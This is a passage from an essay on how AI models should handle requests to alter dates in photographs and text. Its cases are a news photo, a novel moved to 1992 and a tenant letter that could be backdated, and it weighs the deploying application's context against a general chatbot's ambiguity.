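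With the news photograph, the danger is accidental, and the model has almost no reason to refuse. If a picture editor asks for a sharper image of a street after an air strike, the model could invent a shop sign that misleads anyone who later tries to date the photograph, even though the editor didn't want to change the date. If the same editor then asks the model to blur a clock and remove the capture time, the model should do it, because it can't check whether a witness is really at risk, and wrongly refusing could get someone killed.

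Preservation would be a mistake for the novel, since the writer wants the period to change. Inference is more useful here than in any other case, because it would let a model warn that a character in the new 1992 chapter is still queuing for a film that closed ten years earlier. The writer may keep the error on purpose. There is no reason to label the finished chapter as altered.

But suppose the chapter consists of a letter from a tenant to a landlord, and the writer pastes in only the letter and asks the model to date it 14 September. The text could be identical to the letter the real tenant wanted to backdate. The date is a small clue, because a letter moved back eleven days, within the same month as the request, is more likely to be for a real landlord than one dated 1982. It is only a clue because novelists also set books in the present.

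Yang and colleagues leave open a similar question, whether a system should brighten or sharpen an existing harmful picture, and say the answer depends on where the system is used. The company that builds an application often has this information when the model doesn't. A program for managing signed contracts can lock the dates, while one for novelists can let users change them. A general chatbot serves both groups through the same interface. If it can't determine whether the tenant is real, it could ask, or write the letter with the current date and let the user change it by hand.
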